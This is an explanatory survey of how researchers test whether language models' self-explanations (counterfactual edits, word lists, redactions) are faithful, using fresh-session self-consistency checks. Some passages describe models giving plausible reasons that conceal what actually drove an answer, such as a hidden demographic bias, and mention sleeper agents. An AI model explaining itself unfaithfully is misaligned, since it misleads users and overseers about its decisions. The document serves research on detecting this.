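# Testing language model self-explanations by running the model on its own counterfactuals

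## What a self-explanation is and why it needs checking

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can give reasons for their answers when asked. These accounts are called self-explanations. A self-explanation may list the words that mattered to the answer, or show how the input would have to change for the answer to change. Both forms imply something about what the model would do with a different input. Researchers test that implication by changing the input, running the same model again and comparing the new answer with the one the explanation led them to expect.

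In an example from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) showed a CV to Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and asked whether the candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering job, yes or no. The CV listed a bachelor's degree in biology, and the model answered no. They then asked for an edit of five words or fewer that would make the model answer yes, and the model changed the degree to a BSc in computer science. The edit implies that the model answered no because the degree was in biology.

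A recruiter would probably accept that explanation, since many recruiters would have given it themselves. But it would sound just as reasonable if the model had reacted to something else on the CV. Madsen and colleagues recall that in 2018 Amazon found that a hiring system counted membership of a "women's chess club" against a candidate but membership of a "chess club" in their favour. In the experiments of *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), language models picked up demographic traits from cues as slight as a college affiliation and became biased, and their written reasoning did not show the bias. A model like that could reject the biologist because of the university's name and still give the degree as the reason.

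An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it sounds to people, and its faithfulness is how well it matches what actually produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated the two, and illustrated the danger with a courtroom example. A judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences then follow from a reason that played no part in the prediction.

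People can also make better decisions with explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task.

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute language models' tendency to give plausible explanations to their training. The models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people giving reasons. Developers then tune them on people's judgements of their responses. Both stages reward text that reads like good reasoning, and neither compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that commercial demand for friendly interfaces makes this worse. They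 argue this without measuring it, but there is some evidence that convincing explanations can be uninformative. According to Madsen and colleagues, Yanda Chen and others found in 2023 that people thought self-explanations very convincing, but that how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model's answers to related inputs.

### Why explanations have no answer key

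We can't grade an explanation by comparing it with the true one, because nobody has the true one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if researchers already knew which parts of the input mattered to a model, they would have no need to estimate it. A record of a language model's computation exists, but it consists of arithmetic on billions of numbers, none of it labeled with a reason such as "biology degree".

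Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human graders cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they would already have to understand the model to do so. Their ratings end up measuring plausibility instead. Reference explanations from human annotators have the same flaw, since they record what a person thinks the model ought to attend to. They are least useful when the model has made a mistake for reasons no annotator would share, which is when an explanation is most wanted. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that many models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot apply methods that need access to the internals.

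Outsiders can observe only the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg treat an explanation as a claim that a tester can subject to a "stress test". If the biology degree drove the rejection, a CV that differs only in the degree should get a different result. The tester does not need to know the real reason beforehand, or even whether the candidate deserved the job.

Testing a self-explanation against the model's behaviour rests on assumptions. One, which Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the literature, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is a strong assumption, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same list. A match between explanation and behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and some critics hold that such tests measure only consistency, not faithfulness.

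Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a researcher who looks for an input where the two disagree will always find one. They recommended measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and regions of input. Madsen and colleagues partly do this. They mark each explanation as a pass or a fail, then report the share that pass.

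### Erasure

The older of the two test ideas in machine learning is to remove whatever the explanation marks as important and watch the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed this test for image classifiers. The explanations were heat maps, which score every part of a picture for its importance to the classification. Samek and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patch of nine by nine pixels with random values, recorded the classifier's score for the original class, and moved on to the next patch. After a hundred patches, they had replaced about 16% of the picture. A good heat map should make the score fall quickly, so they measured the average drop across these steps and compared it with the drop when they replaced patches in random order.

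The test found differences between methods that people had previously compared mostly by eye. A technique that passes the classifier's score backwards through the network, layer by layer, did best on all three image collections. A simpler technique, based on how strongly the score reacts to tiny changes in each pixel, did worse than random order on one collection. Samek and colleagues added that a heat map shows which parts of an image matter to the classifier's score, and these may not match human intuition. A heat map that highlights only the strokes of a handwritten 3 explains little, because the empty space on the left helps distinguish the digit from an 8.

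Hooker and colleagues pointed out that a photograph with pixels removed is unlike the classifier's training pictures, so the score may fall for that reason, regardless of what information was removed. They tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact pictures, but only 0.5% of the time when they blanked out 90% of the pixels at random. A new classifier trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the drop came from the damage being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

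Their remedy was to remove and retrain: delete the allegedly important pixels from every training and test picture, train fresh classifiers, and see how much accuracy is gone. By that standard several popular methods were no better than a random choice of pixels. The remedy has costs of its own. The retrained classifier is no longer the one whose heat map is at issue, and where two features carry the same information, removing one may change nothing. (A CV that mentions biology under both education and work experience would pose the same problem.)

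A better score after retraining can also mislead. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed heat maps with an ordinary blur, which cannot add information about the classifier, yet the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. The test favours heat maps that highlight compact patches. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after deleting half of each picture as scattered random pixels and 28% after deleting half as one random rectangle, although neither deletion used information about the model.

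Removing words from text also produces strange inputs, because it leaves broken sentences. Someone who can only send prompts to a large language model can't retrain it for every batch of explanations, so tests of self-explanations remove words without retraining, usually leaving a visible marker in their place.

### Counterfactual explanations

The other idea comes from philosophy. *Counterfactuals* (Arregui, 2025) begins with the sentence that opens David Lewis's 1973 book of the same name: if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. Lewis read it as a statement about possible states of affairs in which kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise resemble ours as closely as that allows. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973), a paper from the same year, gives the general rule. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than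 any world with A but not C. It also holds trivially when A is impossible. Lewis used the rule to analyse causes, which he described as things that make a difference from what would have happened without them.

Under this rule, the right comparison for the CV is a version in which the candidate studied computer science and everything else stays the same, as far as possible. A version that also adds ten years at a large software firm differs too much from the original, so we could learn little about the effect of the degree if the model said yes to it.

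In 1968, Robert Stalnaker published an analysis similar to Lewis's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) quotes an earlier statement by Todd from 1964. Lewis deliberately left "closer" vague, and philosophers have since produced many counterexamples to his suggestion that everyday judgements of overall similarity are good enough. We can only imagine the nearest world where kangaroos have no tails. Counterfactuals about a program that takes an input and returns a decision are easier to check, because anyone can edit the input and run the program.

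Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions. Writing about European data protection law, they wanted an explanation that a company could give a rejected applicant without disclosing how its system worked. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because they earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have agreed if they had earned £45,000. Such a statement helps the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or work towards a different one. They credit earlier work by David Martens and Foster Provost, who used both erasure and counterfactuals to explain why a classifier labelled a web page "adult", by finding words whose removal would change the label.

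To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the model *f* fixed and search over inputs. Starting from the original input *x*, they look for a new input *x′* that makes the following sum small:

λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *y′* is the output they want. The first term is large when the model's output misses that target, and the second is the distance between the new input and the old one. They raise the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target.

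The formula for *d* replaces Lewis's vague "closeness", and the choice of formula affects which counterfactual the search finds. Using data about law students, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to differ for a model to predict an average first-year grade. With plain squared distance, the search barely changed one student's entrance exam score but raised the student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, far outside the real range. Grade averages run over a smaller scale than exam scores, so changing them added little to the distance. After they adjusted for the spread of each variable, the search moved the exam score from 18.3 to 34.1 and the grade average only to 2.9.

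A counterfactual also describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended, however distance is defined. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, even if a computer science degree does turn the rejected biologist's no into a yes, the university or the chess club may also have affected the decision.

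### One system that answers and explains

In all this earlier work, the explanation came from outside the model, usually from a separate algorithm that drew the heat map or searched for the counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual search for text, which swaps keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and tests each swap until the classifier gives the target answer. A counterfactual found this way has therefore already been checked against the classifier. In other systems, a second model wrote the edits, sometimes after training on human explanations, and the classifier only filtered them. Madsen and colleagues therefore saw little reason to think that the edits represented the classifier.

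A language model can answer a question and then explain its answer. Mayne and colleagues imagine a clinician whose model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would have to be different for the rating to change, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk at 110. That reply is an untested prediction until someone runs the model on the same patient with the lower blood pressure. A user can do this with the same model in a fresh session, meaning a new conversation that contains neither the original answer nor the explanation.

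There is some reason to hope that the forecast is good. The same parameters produce the answer and the explanation, so in principle the model could draw on, or simulate, its own behaviour when it explains itself. But Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could also pass without this ability, if it imitated people well enough both when answering and when explaining. It would turn down the biologist as a typical recruiter might, and it would propose the computer science degree because a typical recruiter would prefer one. The explanation would then match the answer even though the model had used no information about itself.

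Self-explanations come in several forms, and the form decides how directly anyone can test them. Agarwal and colleagues use the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", which a model classes as negative. Explanations of that answer could look like this:

- Attribution, a list of the input words that the model presents as decisive: "boring".
- Redaction, in which the model blanks out the decisive words itself: "The movie was REDACTED but visually ok".
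- Counterfactual edit, a rewritten input that should get a different answer: "The movie was great but visually ok".
- Free text, an account in ordinary prose: "The reviewer found the film dull, and the faint praise for its looks does not make up for that."

Redactions and counterfactual edits are already new inputs, so a tester can run the model on them directly. An attribution becomes a new input once the tester deletes the words it lists. Free-text explanations include the step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models now write before they answer. Free text is the form most users see and the hardest to check, because it doesn't specify a changed input. The tester first has to work out what the text implies about other inputs, and two careful readers may disagree about that.

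## How the self-consistency check works and what a pass means

Madsen and colleagues call the test that they ran on the rejected biologist's CV a self-consistency check. It has five steps:

1. Classify the input. The tester asks the yes-or-no question about the CV, and the model answers no.
2. Ask for the explanation, here a short edit that would turn the no into a yes.
3. Build the changed input. A counterfactual edit arrives as a finished CV, here with a computer science degree, and the tester only has to cut off any chat around it. If the model had listed decisive words instead, the tester would blank them out in the original CV.
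4. Classify again. In a fresh session, the tester asks the question from step 1 about the changed CV, in the same words.
5. Score the result. The model offered the edit as one that would get a yes, and it now answers yes, so the explanation passes.

Madsen and colleagues also tested the three kinds of explanation on a film review, and only the counterfactual passed. The review calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly awful and the worst in a long time, and complains that it seems to be set in America and gives Kelly an Irish accent. Llama 2 70B classed the review as negative. When they asked it for the decisive words, it listed "awful" and "worst", but it still classed the review as negative with both words blanked out. When they asked it to do the blanking out itself, it removed Kelly's name, "America" and "Irish" but left "awful" and "worst", and again classed the result as negative.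 When they asked it to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, it wrote a largely new review that calls the film a must-see, and classed that one as positive. Most readers would probably have picked the list of words as the best explanation of the three, even though it failed the check.

### Choices in the design

The erasure tests on image classifiers measured how far the classifier's score fell. Many chat models return only text, so they provide no score to measure. According to Madsen and colleagues, Shiyuan Huang and others tried to solve this in 2023 by asking ChatGPT to give its confidence and each word's importance as numbers. The numbers were poorly calibrated, and ChatGPT tended not to label a text positive or negative when important words were missing.

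Madsen and colleagues used discrete answers instead of numbers and gave the model a way to decline. Their prompt for film reviews allows four answers: positive, negative, neutral and unknown. If the model needed the blanked-out words to classify the review, it should choose "unknown" without them. However, discrete answers don't show how much the model's confidence changed. An edit that takes the model from near certainty to a slight preference for the same answer counts as a failure, while a much smaller shift counts as a pass if it changes the answer.

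They replaced each listed word with "[REDACTED]" because deleting the words would leave broken sentences. The classification prompt warns that such markers may appear. They kept this warning and the "unknown" option in every classification, including those of unedited texts, so that differences in the prompt's instructions could not explain a changed answer. The warning had little effect on Llama 2 70B's accuracy.

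They also argue that the markers themselves do no harm, because attributions, where a program inserts the markers afterwards, and redactions, where the model writes them itself, gave similar results. This is weaker evidence, since a model may well write text that it then handles badly as input. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues warn in their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that altered inputs can provoke refusals, and that models sometimes still name a sentiment after every word that carried one has been removed.

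Madsen and colleagues discard every item that the model classified wrongly. Their prompt asks for a counterfactual with the opposite of the correct label. If the model had classified a positive review as negative, the prompt would ask it to make the review negative, and it could pass by returning the text unchanged and classifying it as negative again. Discarding errors prevents this, but it also removes the cases where people most need an explanation, and it means that two models with different errors are tested on different items.

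Later studies avoid the problem by choosing a target label that differs from the model's own answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite of the label the model gave. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) uses a randomly chosen label from those the model did not give.

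Finally, Madsen and colleagues vary the wording. Some prompts ask what the sentiment is, others what "you" would classify it as, and others what "a human" would. Some name the target answer, while others only ask for the opposite of the current one. They vary the wording because an ordinary user asks once, in whatever words come to mind, and may not doubt the reply. They would consider it a significant problem if even one wording produced unfaithful explanations.

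### What counts as a pass

Both Madsen and colleagues and Dehghanighobadi and colleagues pass a counterfactual only if the model gives the answer they asked for. Kalyvas and colleagues accept any change of label. The two rules are equivalent on tasks with two labels, such as those Kalyvas and colleagues use, but can give different results when there are more possible answers.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. A box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds brownies until the weight triples, then 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then enough gummy worms to double the total. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16. The researchers then told it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but in a fresh session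 the model answered 26. The model passes under the looser rule because its answer changed, but it failed to predict its own answer and got the arithmetic wrong.

When the explanation is a list of words, the rules for passing differ even on simple tasks. Madsen and colleagues ask the model for the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment, and it passes only if it can no longer classify the text once those words are redacted. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) requires only that the label changes. For example, a tester might redact "boring" from a review, leaving "The movie was REDACTED but visually ok". If the model switches from negative to positive, the explanation passes under the second rule but fails under the first, because the model still found a sentiment.

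The length of the explanation also matters, because a model that lists half the text will pass easily. Doi and colleagues therefore asked for one word in most of their experiments. They excluded replies that gave more words or used the wrong format, treating these as failures to follow instructions rather than as unfaithful explanations. Madsen and colleagues set no limit. They concede that a model could pass by redacting a whole paragraph, which would be useless to people as an explanation, though they did not see this happen.

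*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests edits to the explanation instead of the input. The model first answers a question with its own explanation in the prompt, then edits that explanation to support another answer. In a new session, it gets the original question with the edited explanation, and it passes if it gives the other answer. A pass shows that the answer follows an explanation placed in the prompt, but not that the explanation describes how the model answered without one. Several of these studies report their pass rate as "faithfulness", but 40% in one study may not mean the same as 40% in another.

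### Why the session must be fresh

If step 4 took place in the original conversation, the model could answer yes just because the earlier messages show that the tester wanted a yes. Madsen and colleagues gave this as their reason for using a new session. To measure how much this matters, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had seven open models generate counterfactuals and classify each one twice, once in a new session and once with the original answer and the edit request still in context. They measured validity, the share of self-generated counterfactuals that get the intended answer.

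The effect was largest on GSM8K, but it was also large on FolkTexts, a set of descriptions of people based on US census data. The model uses each description to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives validity as a percentage, first in a fresh session and then with the earlier conversation in context. In the "direct" columns, the model received only a request for the edit. In the "reasons first" columns, it first had to identify the parts of the input behind its answer and then change only those. The table leaves out Gemma 2 9B, which rarely produced a usable edit on either dataset.

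| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasons first | FolkTexts, direct | FolkTexts, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 → 17 | 0.6 → 24 | 6 → 19 | 26 → 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 → 61 | 10 → 27 | 67 → 99 | 69 → 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 → 52 | 2 → 51 | 68 → 99 | 58 → 93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 → 86 | 74 → 1 | 53 → 99 | 37 → 89 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6 → 85 | 5 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 46 → 55 |
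| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 3 → 54 | 4 → 48 | 34 → 50 | 29 → 25 |

With the direct prompt on GSM8K, every model did far better when it could see the conversation. This may be because a model that can see the request for 25 in the jelly bean problem can answer 25 without doing any arithmetic. A tester who kept the conversation open would have credited Mistral Small with 86% validity, compared with zero in a fresh session.

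Old context can lower validity as well as inflate it, so we can't treat a figure measured with it as an upper limit. Validity for Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 69% to 18% on FolkTexts with the reasons-first prompt, and validity for the distilled DeepSeek model dropped from 92% to 54% on film reviews with the direct prompt. The models may sometimes stick to their first answer when they can see it, but we can't confirm that from the validity figures alone.

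Studies differ on whether the model sees its earlier answer when it writes its explanation. In the CV example, it does. Madsen and colleagues used three sessions in their main experiments, so the model explained the sentiment of a text without seeing its own classification. Doi and colleagues put the answer and the explanation in one session and the check in another. Kalyvas and colleagues compared three ways of prompting, and keeping the answer and the explanation in one dialogue gave the highest pass rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. Showing the model its earlier answer seems harmless as long as the final classification happens in a new session. It also makes the reply more clearly an explanation of that answer rather than just a comment on the text.

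### Consistent outputs and inner workings

Suppose the tester has done all this properly and the biologist's CV passes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) argues that this still doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Tests that change inputs and compare outputs don't examine the process that produced the answer. They show only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other, and consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

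A model trained to imitate both human answers and human explanations might produce answers and explanations that agree, but through different internal processes that need not even share parameters. Parcalabescu and Frank mention "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, as a case where surface consistency would be misleading. They also think that any pass is provisional, because an edit nobody has tried yet may expose an inconsistency. They compare the tester to a policeman who may have to question a suspect for hours before the suspect contradicts himself. A test of the model's internals would be more like a lie detector, which relies on signals that the suspect cannot easily suppress.

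They support the argument by comparing existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples each. If the tests all measured faithfulness, their results should roughly agree. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, tended to give the same answer whatever the testers did to the prompt, so it scored 100% for faithfulness on tests that reward a stable answer and 0% on tests that reward a change.

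I would not give too much weight to the full range for Llama 2, since some of the tests concern explanations written after the answer and others concern reasoning written before it, and a model could be better at one than the other. But results on the tests of reasoning alone still ranged from 1% to 58%, and the GPT-2 result is hard to dismiss.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure compares what the answer and the explanation depended on. They hide random subsets of the input and record how the probability of the answer changes. From this they estimate a contribution φ for each piece of the input, positive if it made the answer more likely and negative if it made it less likely. They then divide each contribution by the total size of all of them:

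*r*ⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ |φᵢ|

They do the same for each word of the explanation and average the results. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. It is 1 if the patterns are the same and −1 if they are opposite. For the CV, a high score would mean that "biology" weighed about as heavily, relative to the other words in the CV, in the rejection as in the explanation.

This gets closer to how the model handles its input, but Parcalabescu and Frank do not claim that it measures faithfulness either. The method also seems poorly suited to counterfactual edits. To write an edited CV, the model has to copy everything it leaves unchanged, so every line contributes to the explanation whether or not it affected the decision.

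One reply to their argument is that behaviour is what most people want explained. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They point out that older explanation methods worked this way, by fitting a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour near a given input. Li's essay on training models to describe themselves, *Introspective Interpretability* (2026), counts accurate descriptions of behaviour as self-consistency, as well as accurate descriptions of internal mechanisms. Li thinks training for such consistency would be worthwhile because it would make models more predictable. Kalyvas and colleagues take the middle position that counterfactuals are useful behavioural evidence about what a model relies on, but don't give direct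 access to its internal reasoning.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate claims about the model's behaviour from claims about its reasons. "With a computer science degree, this CV would get a yes" is a claim about behaviour, and the second run settles it, apart from random variation. A rejected candidate may need nothing more. "The model rejected the CV because of the degree and paid no attention to the university" is a claim about the model's reasons, and one successful edit cannot establish it. Someone who worries that a model is hiding its reasons is interested in the second kind of claim, and for that purpose Parcalabescu and Frank seem right to me.

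### What a failure leaves open

Madsen and colleagues consider failures less informative than passes. If an explanation fails, another prompt or another sample might have produced one that passed, so a failure doesn't prove that the model is unable to explain itself. In the table above, for example, Mistral Small's validity in a fresh session on GSM8K was 0% when the prompt asked directly for an edit and 74% when it asked for the reasons first. Anyone who had tried only the direct prompt would have concluded that the model could not do the task at all. Which prompt works better can vary between models. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans, asking for reasons first cut Llama 3.3 70B's validity from 90% to 47%.

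This is compatible with Parcalabescu and Frank's view that passes are the less conclusive result, because Madsen and colleagues are assessing the model's ability, while Parcalabescu and Frank are assessing individual explanations. A single pass is enough to show that the model can sometimes produce an explanation that works. For an individual explanation, if the model predicts that an edit will get a yes and the edit gets a no, the prediction was wrong, whatever another prompt might have produced. If the edit gets a yes, the explanation may still mislead us about the next CV.

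When an explanation is a list of words, a failure doesn't show that the model named the wrong ones. Doi and colleagues took 1,000 short texts from a sentiment dataset and masked each word in turn to find the one whose loss most reduced the probability of the model's answer. Masking that word changed the answer in only 34% of cases for a model with 7 billion parameters and 30% for one with 13 billion. So a model that always named its most influential word correctly would still fail about two times in three. In the Ned Kelly review, "awful" and "worst" may well have mattered most to the classification, but the complaints about America and the accent were enough to keep the answer negative without them.

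### Passing on common knowledge

Film reviews make it especially easy for a model to pass by imitating people. Anyone who reads English knows that a review calling a film a must-see is positive, and can predict how Llama 2 will classify it without any insight into Llama 2. Li makes a similar point about the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of". "Paris" and "capital" obviously matter more to the next word than "the" does, so a model can say so without examining itself.

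The wording of the prompts adds to the suspicion. By default, Madsen and colleagues ask which words are most important for determining the sentiment of the paragraph, without mentioning the model. When they asked Llama 2 70B about "you" or "a human" instead, the pass rates barely changed. We would expect this if the model answered all three versions from the same general knowledge, but also if it judged reviews as people do.

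Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models passed more often, and that more of their edits fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence. They conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But a model with a better grasp of what people find decisive could produce the same pattern. The basic check cannot separate these two explanations because it does not compare the model with an outsider that has the same information about its behaviour.

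### Random variation between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice, so a single run is not definitive. Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can also alter the answer. A flip may therefore have nothing to do with the degree the model swapped or the words the tester blanked out.

This does apply to Madsen and colleagues, who ran each prompt once. They used a low temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, and reported that the random seed made little difference. Other evidence is mixed. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues repeated their experiments at a higher temperature and generally found similar validity, with exceptions including the two Llama models on FolkTexts. Parcalabescu and Frank ran their collection of tests three times on 100 examples with seven models.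 The results of the existing tests varied widely between runs because the models wrote different explanations each time.

A simple calculation shows how this can distort a pass rate. Suppose the model calls a borderline review negative with probability *p* and the edited version negative with probability *q*. If the model first answered "negative" and any change of answer counts as a pass, the explanation passes with probability 1 − *q*. But running the model again on the unedited review would also produce a "pass" with probability 1 − *p*, so when *p* is 0.7, an edit that has no effect passes 30% of the time. The effect of the edit is the difference, *p* − *q*.

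Testing thousands of reviews doesn't remove this error, because unstable answers consistently raise the pass rate. Running the original and the edited text several times each would remove it, but would take more computing. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, would give a similar baseline for sensitivity to wording. Most classifications of film reviews are probably not borderline, so the correction may often be small, but a tester can't know that without the extra runs.

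Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and call the existing tests unsuitable for self-explanations. They want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions and act on them. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires a way to tell which explanations are faithful.

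## Asking the model which words mattered

A user can ask a model which words it relied on. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to do this for 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT had to score every word and punctuation mark from −1 to 1, to three decimal places, then label the sentence positive or negative and give a confidence between 0 and 1. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it scored "entertainment" and "education" at 0.75, "offers" and "rare" at 0.5, and everything else at zero.

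Huang and colleagues could not see ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they used its stated confidence instead. The usual erasure tests delete the highest-scoring words and measure how far the confidence falls, but ChatGPT's stated confidence barely changed. Deleting a single word left it exactly the same for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT gave its word scores before the label, and for 54.5% when it gave the label first. In one example, ChatGPT gave a confidence of 0.9 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". The confidence was still 0.8 after the researchers deleted "ever", "greatest" and both hyphenated adjectives, leaving only "One of the, movies".

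Huang and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT treats a missing word as a typing error and fills it in, as a person might. The word scores were also coarse. Sentences had 18 words on average, but only about three different scores when ChatGPT gave the scores before the label, and about six when it gave the label first. Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores by putting worked examples in the prompt, but ChatGPT copied the numbers, and a copied number doesn't measure how much a word mattered to the answer. For instance, "great" had a score of 0.825 in an example, and ChatGPT gave it 0.825 in the next sentence too.

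For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran two older methods that need only the model's outputs. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records the change in confidence. LIME deletes many random combinations of words and estimates each word's effect from the results. Deleting the word that ChatGPT itself scored highest changed the label in 16% of sentences when ChatGPT gave the scores before the label, and in 7% when it gave the label first. The figures were 18% and 14% for occlusion, and 13% and 10% for LIME. No method was clearly best across all the tests, even though the three often picked different words. This may mean that the tests could not be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, but Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that all three methods may have been mediocre.

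Asking for scores also changed the answers. ChatGPT labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when the prompt asked only for a label and a confidence, but 88% when it also had to score the words after labelling and 85% when it had to score them first. The scores therefore accompany a slightly different set of answers from the one we wanted to understand. Later studies mostly avoid this by asking for the explanation in a separate message.

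### Word lists and redactions

Later studies also stopped asking for numbers. For an attribution, Madsen and colleagues prompt the model to list the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". A program then replaces every occurrence of each listed word with a marker. Their redaction prompt has the same condition, but asks the model to insert the markers itself and return the whole text.

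In one example, Llama 2 70B is given a text saying that Mary went back to the office and John went back to the bathroom. Asked which words it needs to work out where Mary is, it lists "back" and "office". The program blanks out "office" and both occurrences of "back", and the model answers "unknown". The explanation passes, even though "back" gives no information about where Mary is. Because the check removes all the listed words together, a list with one decisive word can pass no matter how many irrelevant words it includes.

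The same thing happens with a news item about Microsoft raising the storage limit of its Hotmail service to 250MB, after similar moves by Google, Yahoo and Lycos. The model has to judge whether the item supports the statement that Hotmail now offers 250MB. It lists eight terms, including Google, Yahoo and Lycos, which have no bearing on the question, and it passes. One of the eight is "rival(s)", but the program finds no match for it because of the brackets and leaves "rivals" in the text.

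A redaction needs no matching, but the model may alter other words while copying the text. Doi and colleagues discard redactions where this happens.

### Results for the models of 2023

Madsen and colleagues tested five chat models: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Newer models have long since surpassed all five. The table shows the clearest results on their four datasets.

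| Dataset | Task | Word lists | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 25,000 texts | Is this film review positive or negative? | Mistral 7B far ahead of the others | Falcon 40B ahead |
| bAbI-1, 1,000 texts | Where is a person in a short artificial text? | Llama 2 70B did well | Llama 2 70B did well; Falcon 7B beat Falcon 40B |
| MCTest, 600 texts | Multiple-choice question about a story | Llama 2 70B did poorly | Falcon 40B ahead |
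| RTE, 277 texts | Does a paragraph support a statement? | Llama 2 70B did well | Llama 2 70B did well |

Pass rates generally rose with model size. With word lists, Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B did very poorly. But Mistral 7B beat a model ten times its size on film reviews, and the larger Falcon did worse than the smaller one at redacting bAbI-1. Madsen and colleagues found the bAbI-1 result especially surprising because those texts are artificial and contain few important words.

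They attribute the good results on bAbI-1 to the ease of the task, because only a person and a place matter to a human reader. Something similar may hold for RTE, where the answer often depends on a fact that appears once in the paragraph, as in the Hotmail item. A film review usually repeats its verdict in several ways, so blanking out a few words leaves plenty of evidence. This would explain Llama 2 70B's results, but not Mistral's success on film reviews. Mistral may have listed more words, or it may have been more likely to answer "unknown" when the text contained markers. The pass rate can't distinguish either possibility from a better ability to identify the words it used.

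For Llama 2 70B, word lists and redactions had nearly identical pass rates, but the model didn't always pick the same words for both. In the Ned Kelly review, its list and its redaction had no word in common. The two forms can also score differently. Doi and colleagues tested Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 with further training, on whether one sentence follows from another. When the model could choose only one word, blanking out the word it named changed its answer in 18% of cases, while its own redactions changed it in 32%.

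### Agreement with people and agreement with the model

These pass rates don't show whether a model picks words based on its own processing or by predicting what a person would pick. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared the two possibilities on three classification tasks, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' word choices largely agreed with human judgement, but did not fully or accurately reflect the process behind the answer. The paper calls such an explanation the model's "guess", based on its training data.

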